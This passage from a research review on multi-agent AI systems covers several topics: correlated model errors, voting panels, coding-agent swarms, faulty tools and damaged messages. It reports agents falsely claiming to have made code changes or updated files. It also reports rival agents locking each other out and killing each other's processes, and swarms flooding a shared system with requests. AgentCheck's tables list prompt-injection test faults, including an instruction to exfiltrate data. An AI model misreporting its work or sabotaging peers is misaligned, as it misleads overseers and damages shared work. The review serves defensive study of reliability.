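and it correctly goes south only if this is below 36, which requires *w* to be less than about 0.22. With the suppliers, even after everyone has spoken, each agent counts three points for A and 2 + 3*w* for B. It correctly chooses B only if *w* is more than 0.33. No single value works for both. With a smaller lie or more private facts, some value in between might work, but lowering *w* would still make it harder to choose the right supplier.

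A better rule would consider what a claim conflicts with. The liar's report contradicts those of two other scouts, while a report of an extra advantage of supplier B is consistent with what the other agents said. Mythos 5 did best on both tasks, which suggests that the models differ in more than how suspicious they are. But this rule can't catch a false claim that no other agent can contradict. The research agent's €420 million, for example, would pass for a private fact.

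Some direct evidence suggests that added opposition can do damage. Li and colleagues instructed one agent in a group of four to dissent. GPT-4.1 groups improved from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash groups dropped from 89% to 31%. The experiment covered only three tasks, and arguing with teammates isn't quite the same as distrusting them. In the debates with false passages, a general warning about unreliable information did little harm to agents that had read true passages, but those agents didn't depend on one another for the decisive facts.

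### Thirty agents and one branch name

The policy of excluding any agent that two others contradict works only if those two don't make the same mistake, and agents built on the same model often do the same thing without any contact. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents came online at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When each agent in a swarm had to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

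A choice that is harmless when one agent makes it can do serious harm when many agents make it. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claudes. Different contexts may well help, but having models from different developers seems to help less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random guessing among the wrong options would give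 33%. On another set, with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

### What shared mistakes do to a vote

The usual way to put a number on this is to ask how many independent voters a panel is worth. If *n* voters each make errors and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the variance of the panel's average error is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if they were independent. The panel therefore gives as much information as

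*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent voters. With no correlation this is *n*, and with perfect correlation it is 1. However many voters join, it never exceeds 1/*ρ*.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured *ρ* for models that judged which of two responses was better. These are some of their results on the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
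|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding the weak models to the frontier models more than doubled the amount of independent evidence. But the big mixed panel was still less accurate than the three leading models, so a team shouldn't pick voters for their independence alone.

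Agreement among models is also weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for equally accurate models with independent errors. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be debatable, because the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many of the sentences. However, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on legal questions. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

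Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, work out what happens with an unlimited number of voters. In their model, each voter's judgment has a part that all voters share and a part of its own, and adding voters averages out only the second. If each voter is right with probability *p*, the majority's error rate never falls below

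Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*, and *ρ* is now the correlation between the underlying judgments, which is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. For open models from different families, Li and Hai measured *ρ* at about 0.6. Voters who are each wrong 20% of the time would then still be wrong about 14% of the time as a group, however many took part.

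In Li and Hai's tests, asking the same model three times barely helped. The typical correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority answer reduced the error measure by only 0.001. Repeated attempts helped more in the million-move puzzle, probably because most mistakes there were random slips that another attempt usually corrected. Li and Hai's models were judging questions such as whether a claim was true or a program was correct, and a model that misjudges such a question will tend to give the same wrong answer each time.

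### What they do to a review

A reviewer only helps with mistakes that it wouldn't make itself. Suppose an analyst answers 100 four-option questions and gets 20 wrong. The reviewer is equally accurate and approves any answer that matches its own. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would also be wrong on 4 of those 20. It would pick the same wrong option in about a third of those cases, so it would approve about one false answer. With an error correlation of 0.5, it would be wrong on 12 of the 20. If it picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it approves about seven false answers.

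Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it gave them credit for mistakes it also made. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report that a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

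Using a different model as the reviewer should therefore catch more errors, and Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found some evidence that it does. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. These percentages also come from the more successful runs, and with other runs the mixed pair found as few as 44.7%.

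### Many agents in one codebase

Teams of programming agents are a good test of these problems because each agent builds on files that others may be changing. An agent normally works on its own copy of the code and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main version. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that found 79.4% of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents were open at the same time as another agent's.

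Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests as the swarms grew, and the drop was steepest for the two oldest models. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

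Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely by staying out of one another's files. Anthropic measures this with a code-sharing score. For each file an agent has worked on, the score takes the proportion that other agents wrote, then averages these proportions, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote more itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another scores

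(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.23.

An agent that never touches a shared file scores 0. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and relatively high sharing, though its sharing was still low in absolute terms.

When agents keep to separate files, a mistake can't spread as far, but no other agent works closely enough with the code to notice it. A high merge rate is also weak evidence of quality, since all the games were bad, whichever model built them.

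Code written by two agents can merge cleanly and still be wrong. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents a different feature to add to the same code, in 652 tasks, and tested the merged result. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent building both features. Letting the agents send messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents carefully agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use.

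Some of the messages were false. One agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on this, but the check wasn't in the merged code. The partner couldn't have verified the claim, because each agent worked on a separate copy. This is the hidden-profile problem again, except that the information only one agent has is false. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste in the actual code they are promising. The models they tested are older than most of Anthropic's, so the success rates are probably out of date.

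It is less clear whether a hierarchy helps. Telling Anthropic's agents to take orders from a CEO agent made little difference to the games. But Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that giving agents different roles solved most of the coordination problems at Cursor, which makes AI coding software. When twenty agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, they slowed to the output of two or three. Without locks on the file, they avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes. Cursor then had planner agents create the tasks and worker agents complete them without coordinating with one another. This allowed hundreds of workers to work on one project for weeks. The results may differ because Cursor changed what each agent had to do, whereas Anthropic changed only the prompt. Lin's account is a company's report on its own system, without a controlled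 comparison.

Agents can also be wrong about one another. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when they were only following conflicting instructions. The agents locked one another out and wrote programs that kept killing their rivals' processes. In 98% of Mythos 5's runs the agents eventually agreed on a truce, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or was never settled. Truces became possible when agents recognised that the others had different orders, which they could have learned at the start by asking.

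### A search that suited a team

The clearest success in Anthropic's experiments was on a task where agents didn't need to rely on one another. A swarm of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

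With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. The swarm used about four times as many tokens, 27 million against 6.5 million, and roughly half of its findings were outside the directories where the independent agents had to look. Inside those directories, the two methods found about the same number of vulnerabilities per token. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found.

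The swarm's advantage seems to come from choosing where to look. Its agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of vulnerability, which also made them less alike than the 30 agents with the same branch name. An agent that overlooked a bug didn't harm the others' work, and a false alarm counted only if it got past the reviewers and the arbiter. But the arbiter was also an agent, and if it shared the searchers' mistaken ideas about what counts as a vulnerability, some of the 266 could be false alarms.

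## Wrong results from tools

Agents that distrust one another's reports can still share a mistake if they got it from the same tool. Experiments on faulty tools show that agents handle most error messages sensibly but accept about half of the bad data that arrives without one. Bad data is more likely than an error message to reach other agents, because the agent that accepts it passes it on as fact.

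### From request to result

An error can enter at any step of a tool call. The model picks a tool from a list in its context and fills in the parameters, for example by querying a market database with the country set to Germany and the year set to 2025. The harness, the ordinary code that runs the agent, sends the request to the tool and returns a result or an error message. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for these requests and replies that works with any company's models.

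| Error | Example | Error message? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent queries a database of exports instead of sales | Usually not |
| Wrong parameters | It sets the year to 2019 or misspells "Germany" | Sometimes |
| Failed call | The database times out | Usually |
| Stale or partial result | The database returns an old total, or only the first page | No |
| False result in normal form | It returns €420 million when the total is €310 million | No |
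| Call never made | The agent credits the €420 million to a database it never queried | No |

When *ToolRobustBench* (2026) disturbed different parts of this process, failures most often began with wrong parameters, and next most often with the wrong tool. Many tools accept wrong parameters without returning an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested 15 public research services and found that 11 returned a normal-looking result for at least one plausible mistake. Some ignored a filter with a wrong name, so a request for German sales might return sales for the whole world.

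Agents also misreport what they did. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' reports of agent failures, 10.3% of the reports described an agent misreporting its own actions. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

### Twelve faults in AgentCheck

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents software that changes a single tool response and keeps everything else the same. The agent first does a task normally while the software records every tool response. The agent then repeats the task with the recorded responses, except for the altered one. If the agent now makes different calls, they go to the real tools. The researchers tested 12 types of fault, with 10 scenarios each, on five agents built from four models.

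| Fault | What counts as a pass | Average passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Admits the failure and invents nothing | 8.6 |
| Server error | Reports the error | 9.4 |
| Permission denied | Reports the refusal | 8.8 |
| Renamed or missing field | Notices the mismatch | 10.0 |
| Out-of-date value | Warns that it may be old | 5.0 |
| Two tools contradict each other | Mentions the conflict | 5.2 |
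| Answer to a different question | Notices the mismatch | 4.6 |
| Empty result, no error | Doesn't treat it as a negative finding | 4.2 |
| Hidden instruction in the result | Doesn't follow it | 10.0 |
| Hidden instruction in the tool's description | Doesn't follow it | 9.2 |
| Invented fact in the result | Doesn't repeat it | 9.8 |
| Instruction to send data to an attacker | Doesn't send it | 7.8 |

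The scores count scenarios passed under fixed rules and don't rate answer quality. After a timeout or server error, an agent passes by admitting that it couldn't get the data. The 9s therefore show that agents usually admit these failures, not that they complete the task despite them.

Agents passed 92% of the scenarios in which the tool visibly failed, but only 48% of those in which it returned bad data. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The tool's response included the year, but three of the five agents still presented the figure as current. The other two noticed and gave a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion.

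The invented facts also came without an error message, yet agents almost never repeated them. So a missing error message can't fully explain the low scores for bad data. Agents may have avoided repeating the invented facts because they contradicted the model's training data, whereas an old census figure was once true and could match that data.

Small differences in the table mean little. The Llama 3.3 70B agent passed 8 of the 10 server-error scenarios in the main comparison but only 5 in a later run without any protection. Mazumder and Lia also wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and suggest treating the findings as a hypothesis.

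In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found a similar contrast and also measured how often agents report a problem when nothing is wrong. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks. They treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% with no planted fault. Compared with trials with no planted fault, an error message raised the rate by about 65 percentage points and a wrong value by 32. Reasoning models noticed faults less often than the matching models without extended reasoning, by 9.3 percentage points.

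### Does a larger model cope better?

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) planted faults based on problems that developers had reported. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and had GPT-4o classify each problem by type and duration. They then planted faults in roughly the proportions they had found: 71% error messages, 19% wrong or malformed results, and 10% delays or missing replies. In 91% of cases the fault was permanent, affecting every later call once it began.

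The researchers ran 25 tasks on two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. They used three agent frameworks and repeated each task three times. With faults, the average score for task completion fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

The title's claim that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance" is based on the share of its normal score that each model kept when there were faults. The estimated difference between the two models' shares was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37, on a scale where 1 is the whole score. The models kept only about 40% of their scores on average, so with an interval this wide, either model could have a substantial advantage. When there were faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%, but about half of that gap existed without faults.

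A more basic limitation is that the two models did about equally well without faults, scoring between 8.1 and 8.4 on completed runs, so the experiment compares two model sizes but hardly tests whether a more capable model handles faults better. Both models date from August 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. The choice of model made a large difference in AgentCheck, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 29 of the 40 bad-data scenarios and Llama passed 13.

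The 60% drop also doesn't measure how often agents were fooled, because most of the faults cut the agent off from its data and the scoring gave little credit for admitting this. One agent scored 0 after explaining that it couldn't use the map search and offering another approach, though AgentCheck would have rewarded its honesty. Another scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task after converting units from memory instead of calling a tool. Plausible answers with little or no tool evidence were also nearly as common without faults (21 of 450 runs) as with them (27 of 450), so faults weren't the main reason agents skipped their tools.

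### When the error reaches a second agent

These studies test agents that work alone. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that in a team, an agent that reports "the database was unavailable" gives the next agent a chance to look elsewhere. It also found that agents go wrong when they first read the bad data, before they retry anything. The next agent then receives a wrong result that looks like any other finding.

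Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 do chains of three to seven calculations, each of which used the previous result. When a tool reported a failure, the model did the calculation itself and no later step went wrong. When the researchers planted corrupted context or conflicting outputs, every later step was wrong, and retrying didn't help. This is partly due to the design, because an uncorrected error in such a chain has to spread. Also, few real tools are as easy to replace as a calculator. When the researchers presented the same calculations as a loan application that passed through four roles, the share of correct final results after a tool failure fell from 100% to 70%.

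In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) studied a more realistic team of specialised agents that shared a workspace, with a coordinator choosing who went next. The tasks required reading attached files, and the researchers damaged the extracted content before the agents used it, for example by swapping columns in a table. They compared 614 damaged runs with clean runs of the same tasks. In 40.3% of the pairs, the team changed its approach and still got the right answer, typically using 1.5 times as many tokens. In 15.3%, it worked much as usual and got a wrong answer, using about the normal number of tokens. A company that watched only for unusual activity would have investigated many of the successful runs and missed these failures.

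In one example of a detour, a team of agents has to find the division with the fastest revenue growth. A tool misreads the merged header cells of a table, so the analysis agent calculates growth from the wrong columns. The results are absurd, and the planner tries other readings of the table until the job has grown from three steps to nine. A plausible result from the wrong column, such as 8% growth, would probably have gone into the report unnoticed. A simple check that the headers lined up with the columns would have caught the error in either case.

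### A thin search result and a lopsided report

Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI* describes an error that spread through a team of agents built to analyse questions such as whether to rewrite a Python program in Rust. Nobody had planted the error.

1. An Advocate agent and a Skeptic agent researched opposite sides of the question at the same time.
2. The Advocate's searches each returned three or four solid pieces of evidence. The Skeptic used search terms that matched the available material poorly and got one generic result, with no error message.
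3. Each agent wrote a brief. The Advocate's had citations, while the Skeptic's had little to support it.
4. A Synthesizer agent read the two briefs but not the search results, and gave more weight to the one with better sources.
5. The final analysis leaned heavily to one side.

None of the agents had to state anything false. The Synthesizer couldn't tell whether there was little evidence against a rewrite or the Skeptic had searched badly, and its judgment was reasonable given the briefs. The developer found the cause only by reading the tool outputs step by step.

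The account doesn't explain why the analysis argued against changes that the developer says deserved support, when weak research by the Skeptic should have tilted it toward supporting them. Sentry also sells software for inspecting agents, so it has an interest in such stories. A direct test would give the Skeptic a good search result, keep everything else the same, and check whether the tilt disappears.

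### Two agents, one faulty source

Suppose two analysts want to know whether the German market is worth more than €400 million, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. They use separate databases, each of which is right 90% of the time, and both report yes. If the databases err independently, the chance that the answer really is yes is

0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 98.8%.

If both analysts used the same database and read it correctly, the second answer adds nothing and the chance is still 90%. The writer receives the same two messages in both cases.

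When agents share a source, they also lose the chance to outvote its mistakes. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave false information either to every agent that read the shared task or to only one. Across three Qwen models and six ways of organising a team, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when the agents shared the false input and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The false information came with the task rather than from a tool, but a faulty database that every agent uses would also put false information in all their contexts.

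In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) measured how misleading agreement becomes as reports from one source multiply. A small Claude model read somewhat inaccurate memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue, which averaged about 500. As with Li and Hai's voters, adding readers averages out only the errors they don't share. Readers of the same memo shared its error and tended to misread it in the same ways.

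A simple program pooled the estimates as if each had a separate source, and gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range did so 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. Bara's figures imply that the program's estimate of its typical error fell from about 66 to 15, while its actual error rose from about 63 to 84. The error rose because the program gave less and less weight to typical revenues. With 16 reports from 16 separate memos, the range contained the true revenue 92.7% of the time.

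The wording of the reports doesn't reveal their common source. Bara tested a program that grouped similar reports to count their sources. Changing only the wording changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while increasing the number of sources from one to four changed it by 0.04.

A reviewer who can read the original material may still accept a false conclusion that other agents appear to agree on. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed of true fragments that suggested a false conclusion. They accepted it more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or had a judge who could read the original posts.

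### Retries, typed results and second sources

Retrying works well when a fault is brief. On the Llama agent, Mazumder and Lia found that automatic retries raised the number of passes from 3 to 10 for timeouts, from 5 to 10 for server errors and from 3 to 10 for refused permissions. But their software altered only one response, so the second call always succeeded. A real system that refuses permission once will usually refuse it again, and most of the faults in Iannillo and colleagues' collection were permanent. Retries made almost no difference to bad data, because nothing triggers a retry.

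Typed outputs have fixed, labelled fields, such as a value, a currency, a year and a status, which a program can check. A clear status field can reduce fabrication. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response was marked as a failure, and adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut it about tenfold. But a tool that doesn't detect its own error will mark the result as a success, and €420 million fits the format as well as €310 million does. In AgentCheck, format checks raised Llama's passes on empty results from 1 to 4 but hardly helped with other bad data.

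Asking agents to be careful did little in these experiments. Kraishan told agents to check each result, but they noticed no more faults than before. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, an unprotected agent had a wrong-answer rate of 74.0%, and the rate stayed close to that when warnings were attached to suspect results. A harness that withheld the suspect values reduced it to 1.7%. The agents mostly gave no answer rather than the right one, but this is a big improvement for a team because another agent can respond to a missing answer.

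Checking against a second source can recover the right answer if that source doesn't share the fault. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gave agents corrupted results but let them consult the underlying data. When only the first result was corrupted, an ordinary second attempt did well, so some of the apparent benefit of checking may come from trying again. When the checks were corrupted too, agents still adopted wrong answers after checking. Querying the same database twice is therefore a poor check, even if two different agents do it.

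### Passing on the evidence

If the Synthesizer had received the raw search results, it could have seen that the Skeptic had only one. Given raw results, the reviewer in Singh and Pawar's financial chain could also have checked the report against them. But raw results take up a lot of context, and a raw result from a faulty database is just as false as a summary of it.

Not every agent needs retrieved documents. Yu and colleagues compared giving them to every agent with giving them to only one, chosen using a model of how errors spread through the team. Giving them to one agent used 55 to 60% as many tokens. Accuracy was 2 percentage points lower with one Qwen model, 4 points higher with another, and more than 2 points lower with a third.

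Provenance, a record of where each claim came from, is much shorter than the raw result. When Bara's pooling program had a record of which reports came from the same memo, its range contained the true revenue 85 to 94% of the time, however many reports there were. After Bara also allowed for the readers' shared mistakes, the figure rose to 94 to 95%. The evidence comes from one small model and artificial memos, but the correction should apply wherever several agents read one source.

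The record should include a result's limits as well as its source. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) points out that a harmless limit in a tool can become a serious error when an agent treats a partial result as complete. A label such as "first 50 of 600 records" would prevent this. The harness should write these labels, because agents can invent sources as well as tool calls.

Provenance shows that two reports share a source but not whether the source is right. Using it as a strict filter can also discard true claims. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that rules that rejected copied claims also rejected most of the true ones.

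## Damaged messages and shared memory

A team can go wrong even when its tools work and every agent reasons well. A message may arrive late, twice, incomplete or not at all, or go to the wrong agent. Two agents may also work from different versions of the same file. In the largest experiment on such faults, nearly all task failures caused by lost messages showed an immediate sign of trouble, but most of those caused by incomplete messages showed none. Teams recovered only when they could still reach an undamaged copy of the information.

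### Two agents and one record

Suppose the air-purifier team's notes give German shop sales as €200 million, online sales as €100 million and the total as €300 million. One agent learns that online sales were really €130 million, and another that shop sales were €180 million.

1. Both agents read version 7 of the record.
2. The first agent corrects the online figure and saves the whole record as version 8, with a total of €330 million.
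3. The second agent, still working from version 7, corrects the shop figure and saves the whole record with a total of €280 million.

The online correction is gone. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, they would have reached the correct total of €310 million. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) calls this stale generation. An agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first agent then writes something based on the old value.

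The standard fix in databases is to accept a save only if the record hasn't changed since the writer read it. The second agent's save would fail, and the agent would have to read version 8 and make its correction there. *S-Bus* (2026) adds this check to text that agents share, because common frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen have no rules about who may overwrite what.

Agents can also undermine each other without editing the same record. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a live computer cluster where a faulty update had left three services running a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair the affected services, while Agent B had to make a trial copy of one of them for the next release. A listed the affected services before the copy existed, and B copied the service before A had repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still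 ran the bad version. Running the agents one at a time, in either order, would have produced the correct result.

Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently. But A's final check listed the new copy, and A decided the copy was outside its job, so a more careful agent might have caught the problem.

The researchers built ten pairs of tasks that conflict like this and ran each pair ten times. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended in a correct state. Locking whatever an agent had read prevented most errors but saved almost no time compared with running the agents one after the other, because agents read widely and kept blocking each other. Making an agent start over after a conflict was slower than running them one after the other and used 1.83 times as many tokens. The best method was to notify an agent when something it had read had changed and let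 it decide what to redo. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other, and the agent misjudged the notice in only five of 100 runs. The researchers chose the pairs to conflict, so the 13% doesn't measure how often agents clash in practice.

All these methods depend on tracking what each agent has read. Lyu and colleagues point out that S-Bus could not detect 74% of the reads in its own test on coding tasks.

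### What the receiver sees

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies communication faults, drawing on 31 technical standards and earlier studies. It separates the cause of a fault, such as a broken network connection, from what the receiving agent sees, what the team then does, and whether the task fails. It identifies seven kinds of fault that the receiver can see.

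| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Late message | The analyst's figures arrive after the writer's deadline |
| Missing message | The figures never arrive |
| Changed meaning | The German total arrives labelled as the French one |
| Incomplete message | The total arrives without its year or source |
| Repeated message | The same request arrives twice |
| Old or out-of-order message | Last week's figures arrive after this week's |
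| Broken format | A sentence arrives where the program expects a number |

A repeated message can be harmless if it only sets a total to €310 million again, but it can be serious if it causes an agent to send a customer the same invoice twice.

The type of network fault often doesn't determine what the agent sees. In 3,600 runs with network faults, 36% showed none of the tracked symptoms. The same fixed delay produced a late message in 58% of cases and a timeout in the rest. Damaged network packets mostly had no visible effect, presumably because ordinary network software detects and resends them. That software can't detect when an agent leaves information, such as the year, out of a message.

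Briefly delaying a message might make a run much longer. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a team of programming agents. They define amplification as the extra running time divided by the delay. It averaged 59.2, but the median was only 6.6, so a few very long runs account for most of the average. The delay doesn't change the text any agent reads, so much of the extra time could be ordinary variation between runs.

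### Damage at three points in the work

Zhou and colleagues' main experiment used 100 tasks from an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, software repair and a simulated company. They damaged messages at three points: when an agent requested work, when a tool result came back, and when a worker handed its evidence to the agent that would check it or make the decision.

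The study compared three teams. In the sequential team, a planner instructed a worker, a verifier checked the worker's evidence, and a final agent decided. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor gave the worker its task and judged the result. The "flat" team was the sequential team plus a direct route that carried an undamaged copy of the worker's evidence to the final agent. All three teams ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two smaller Qwen models.

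Of 15,882 runs with a fault, 80.2% failed. The flat team succeeded in 53.0% of its faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential team and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. The main experiment's design partly explains this gap, because five of its six conditions damaged the evidence handoff, the only point where the flat team had a second route. When the researchers damaged a request or a tool result instead, the flat team's advantage was less than one percentage point.

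In the administration tasks, the effect of losing a message depended on when it was lost. When a tool result went missing, the worker was still browsing and could often look at another page. In 110 such runs with DeepSeek and no second route, 82 workers later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the evidence handoff went missing, the browsing was over, no agent looked anything up again, and all 110 runs failed.

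In a matched set of 1,408 cases, switching to a different model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the second route rescued 19% to 27%. None of the three models is among the best of late 2026, but even a better model can't use evidence it doesn't receive.

### Which faults go unnoticed

About two thirds of the failed runs had complete records of whether anything flagged the fault. In 20.7% of those runs, the team carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. The rate depended heavily on which fault occurred.

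| Fault | Failures with no immediate sign |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Meaning of the evidence changed | 26.3% |
| Old evidence delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

A lost message usually stops the work, but an incomplete one can go unnoticed because it still looks like a message. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a message that was missing three required pieces of evidence.

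The final answer in that case was correct, but the run counted as a failure because some tasks also required the right supporting evidence. This scoring probably also explains an odd result from the flat team. On software repair, the team failed in 100% of runs with incomplete evidence, although the final agent had a complete copy, and in only 3.1% of runs where the evidence had changed meaning. On shopping tasks, it failed less often with incomplete evidence (53.0%) than with evidence that had changed meaning (99.6%). So no single fault is the worst across tasks, and the failure rates depend on the evidence each task requires.

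The second route barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of the sequential team's runs and 16.6% of the flat team's. Because the flat team failed much less often overall, about half of its failures were silent. A company that added a second route would see far fewer failures, but a larger share of them would be silent and therefore harder to find.

### Sending a message again or checking it

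In a smaller study of 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two protections. The first resent lost requests and ignored duplicates. The second checked whether the evidence was complete and consistent, and fetched it again if not. Of 106 failures without protection, resending fixed 68% and checking fixed the other 32%; no failure was fixed by both. Resending can't repair a message that arrived with a piece missing, and checking the evidence can't help if the request never reached the worker.

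Agents that fetch evidence again need to get it from the source, because a second copy of a corrupted message is just as wrong. When the corruption affected only the first handoff, protection raised the sequential team's successes from 0 to 18 out of 18 runs. When the corruption also affected the replacement, none of the 18 runs succeeded. The flat team still succeeded in all 18 because it had a second route, until the researchers corrupted that route too.

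### Fifteen faults and three teams

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted a wider range of faults, both within agents and between them, by rewriting prompts, altering agents' outputs or redirecting messages.

| Where | Type | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Within an agent | Planning | Impossible plan, loss of critical information |
| | Memory | Forgotten observations, context too long |
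| | Reasoning | Hallucination |
| | Action | Wrong tool, wrong parameters, wrong format |
| Between agents | Configuration | Unclear role, blind trust |
| | Instruction | Contradictory instructions, vague instructions |
| | Communication | Messages in a loop, a flood of duplicates, messages to the wrong agents |

They tested three existing teams running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles, and its agents share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends faulty reasoning back for revision. Camel has two agents that shop online together. To calculate the robustness score, they took the tasks a team could do without faults and measured the share it could still do with faults.

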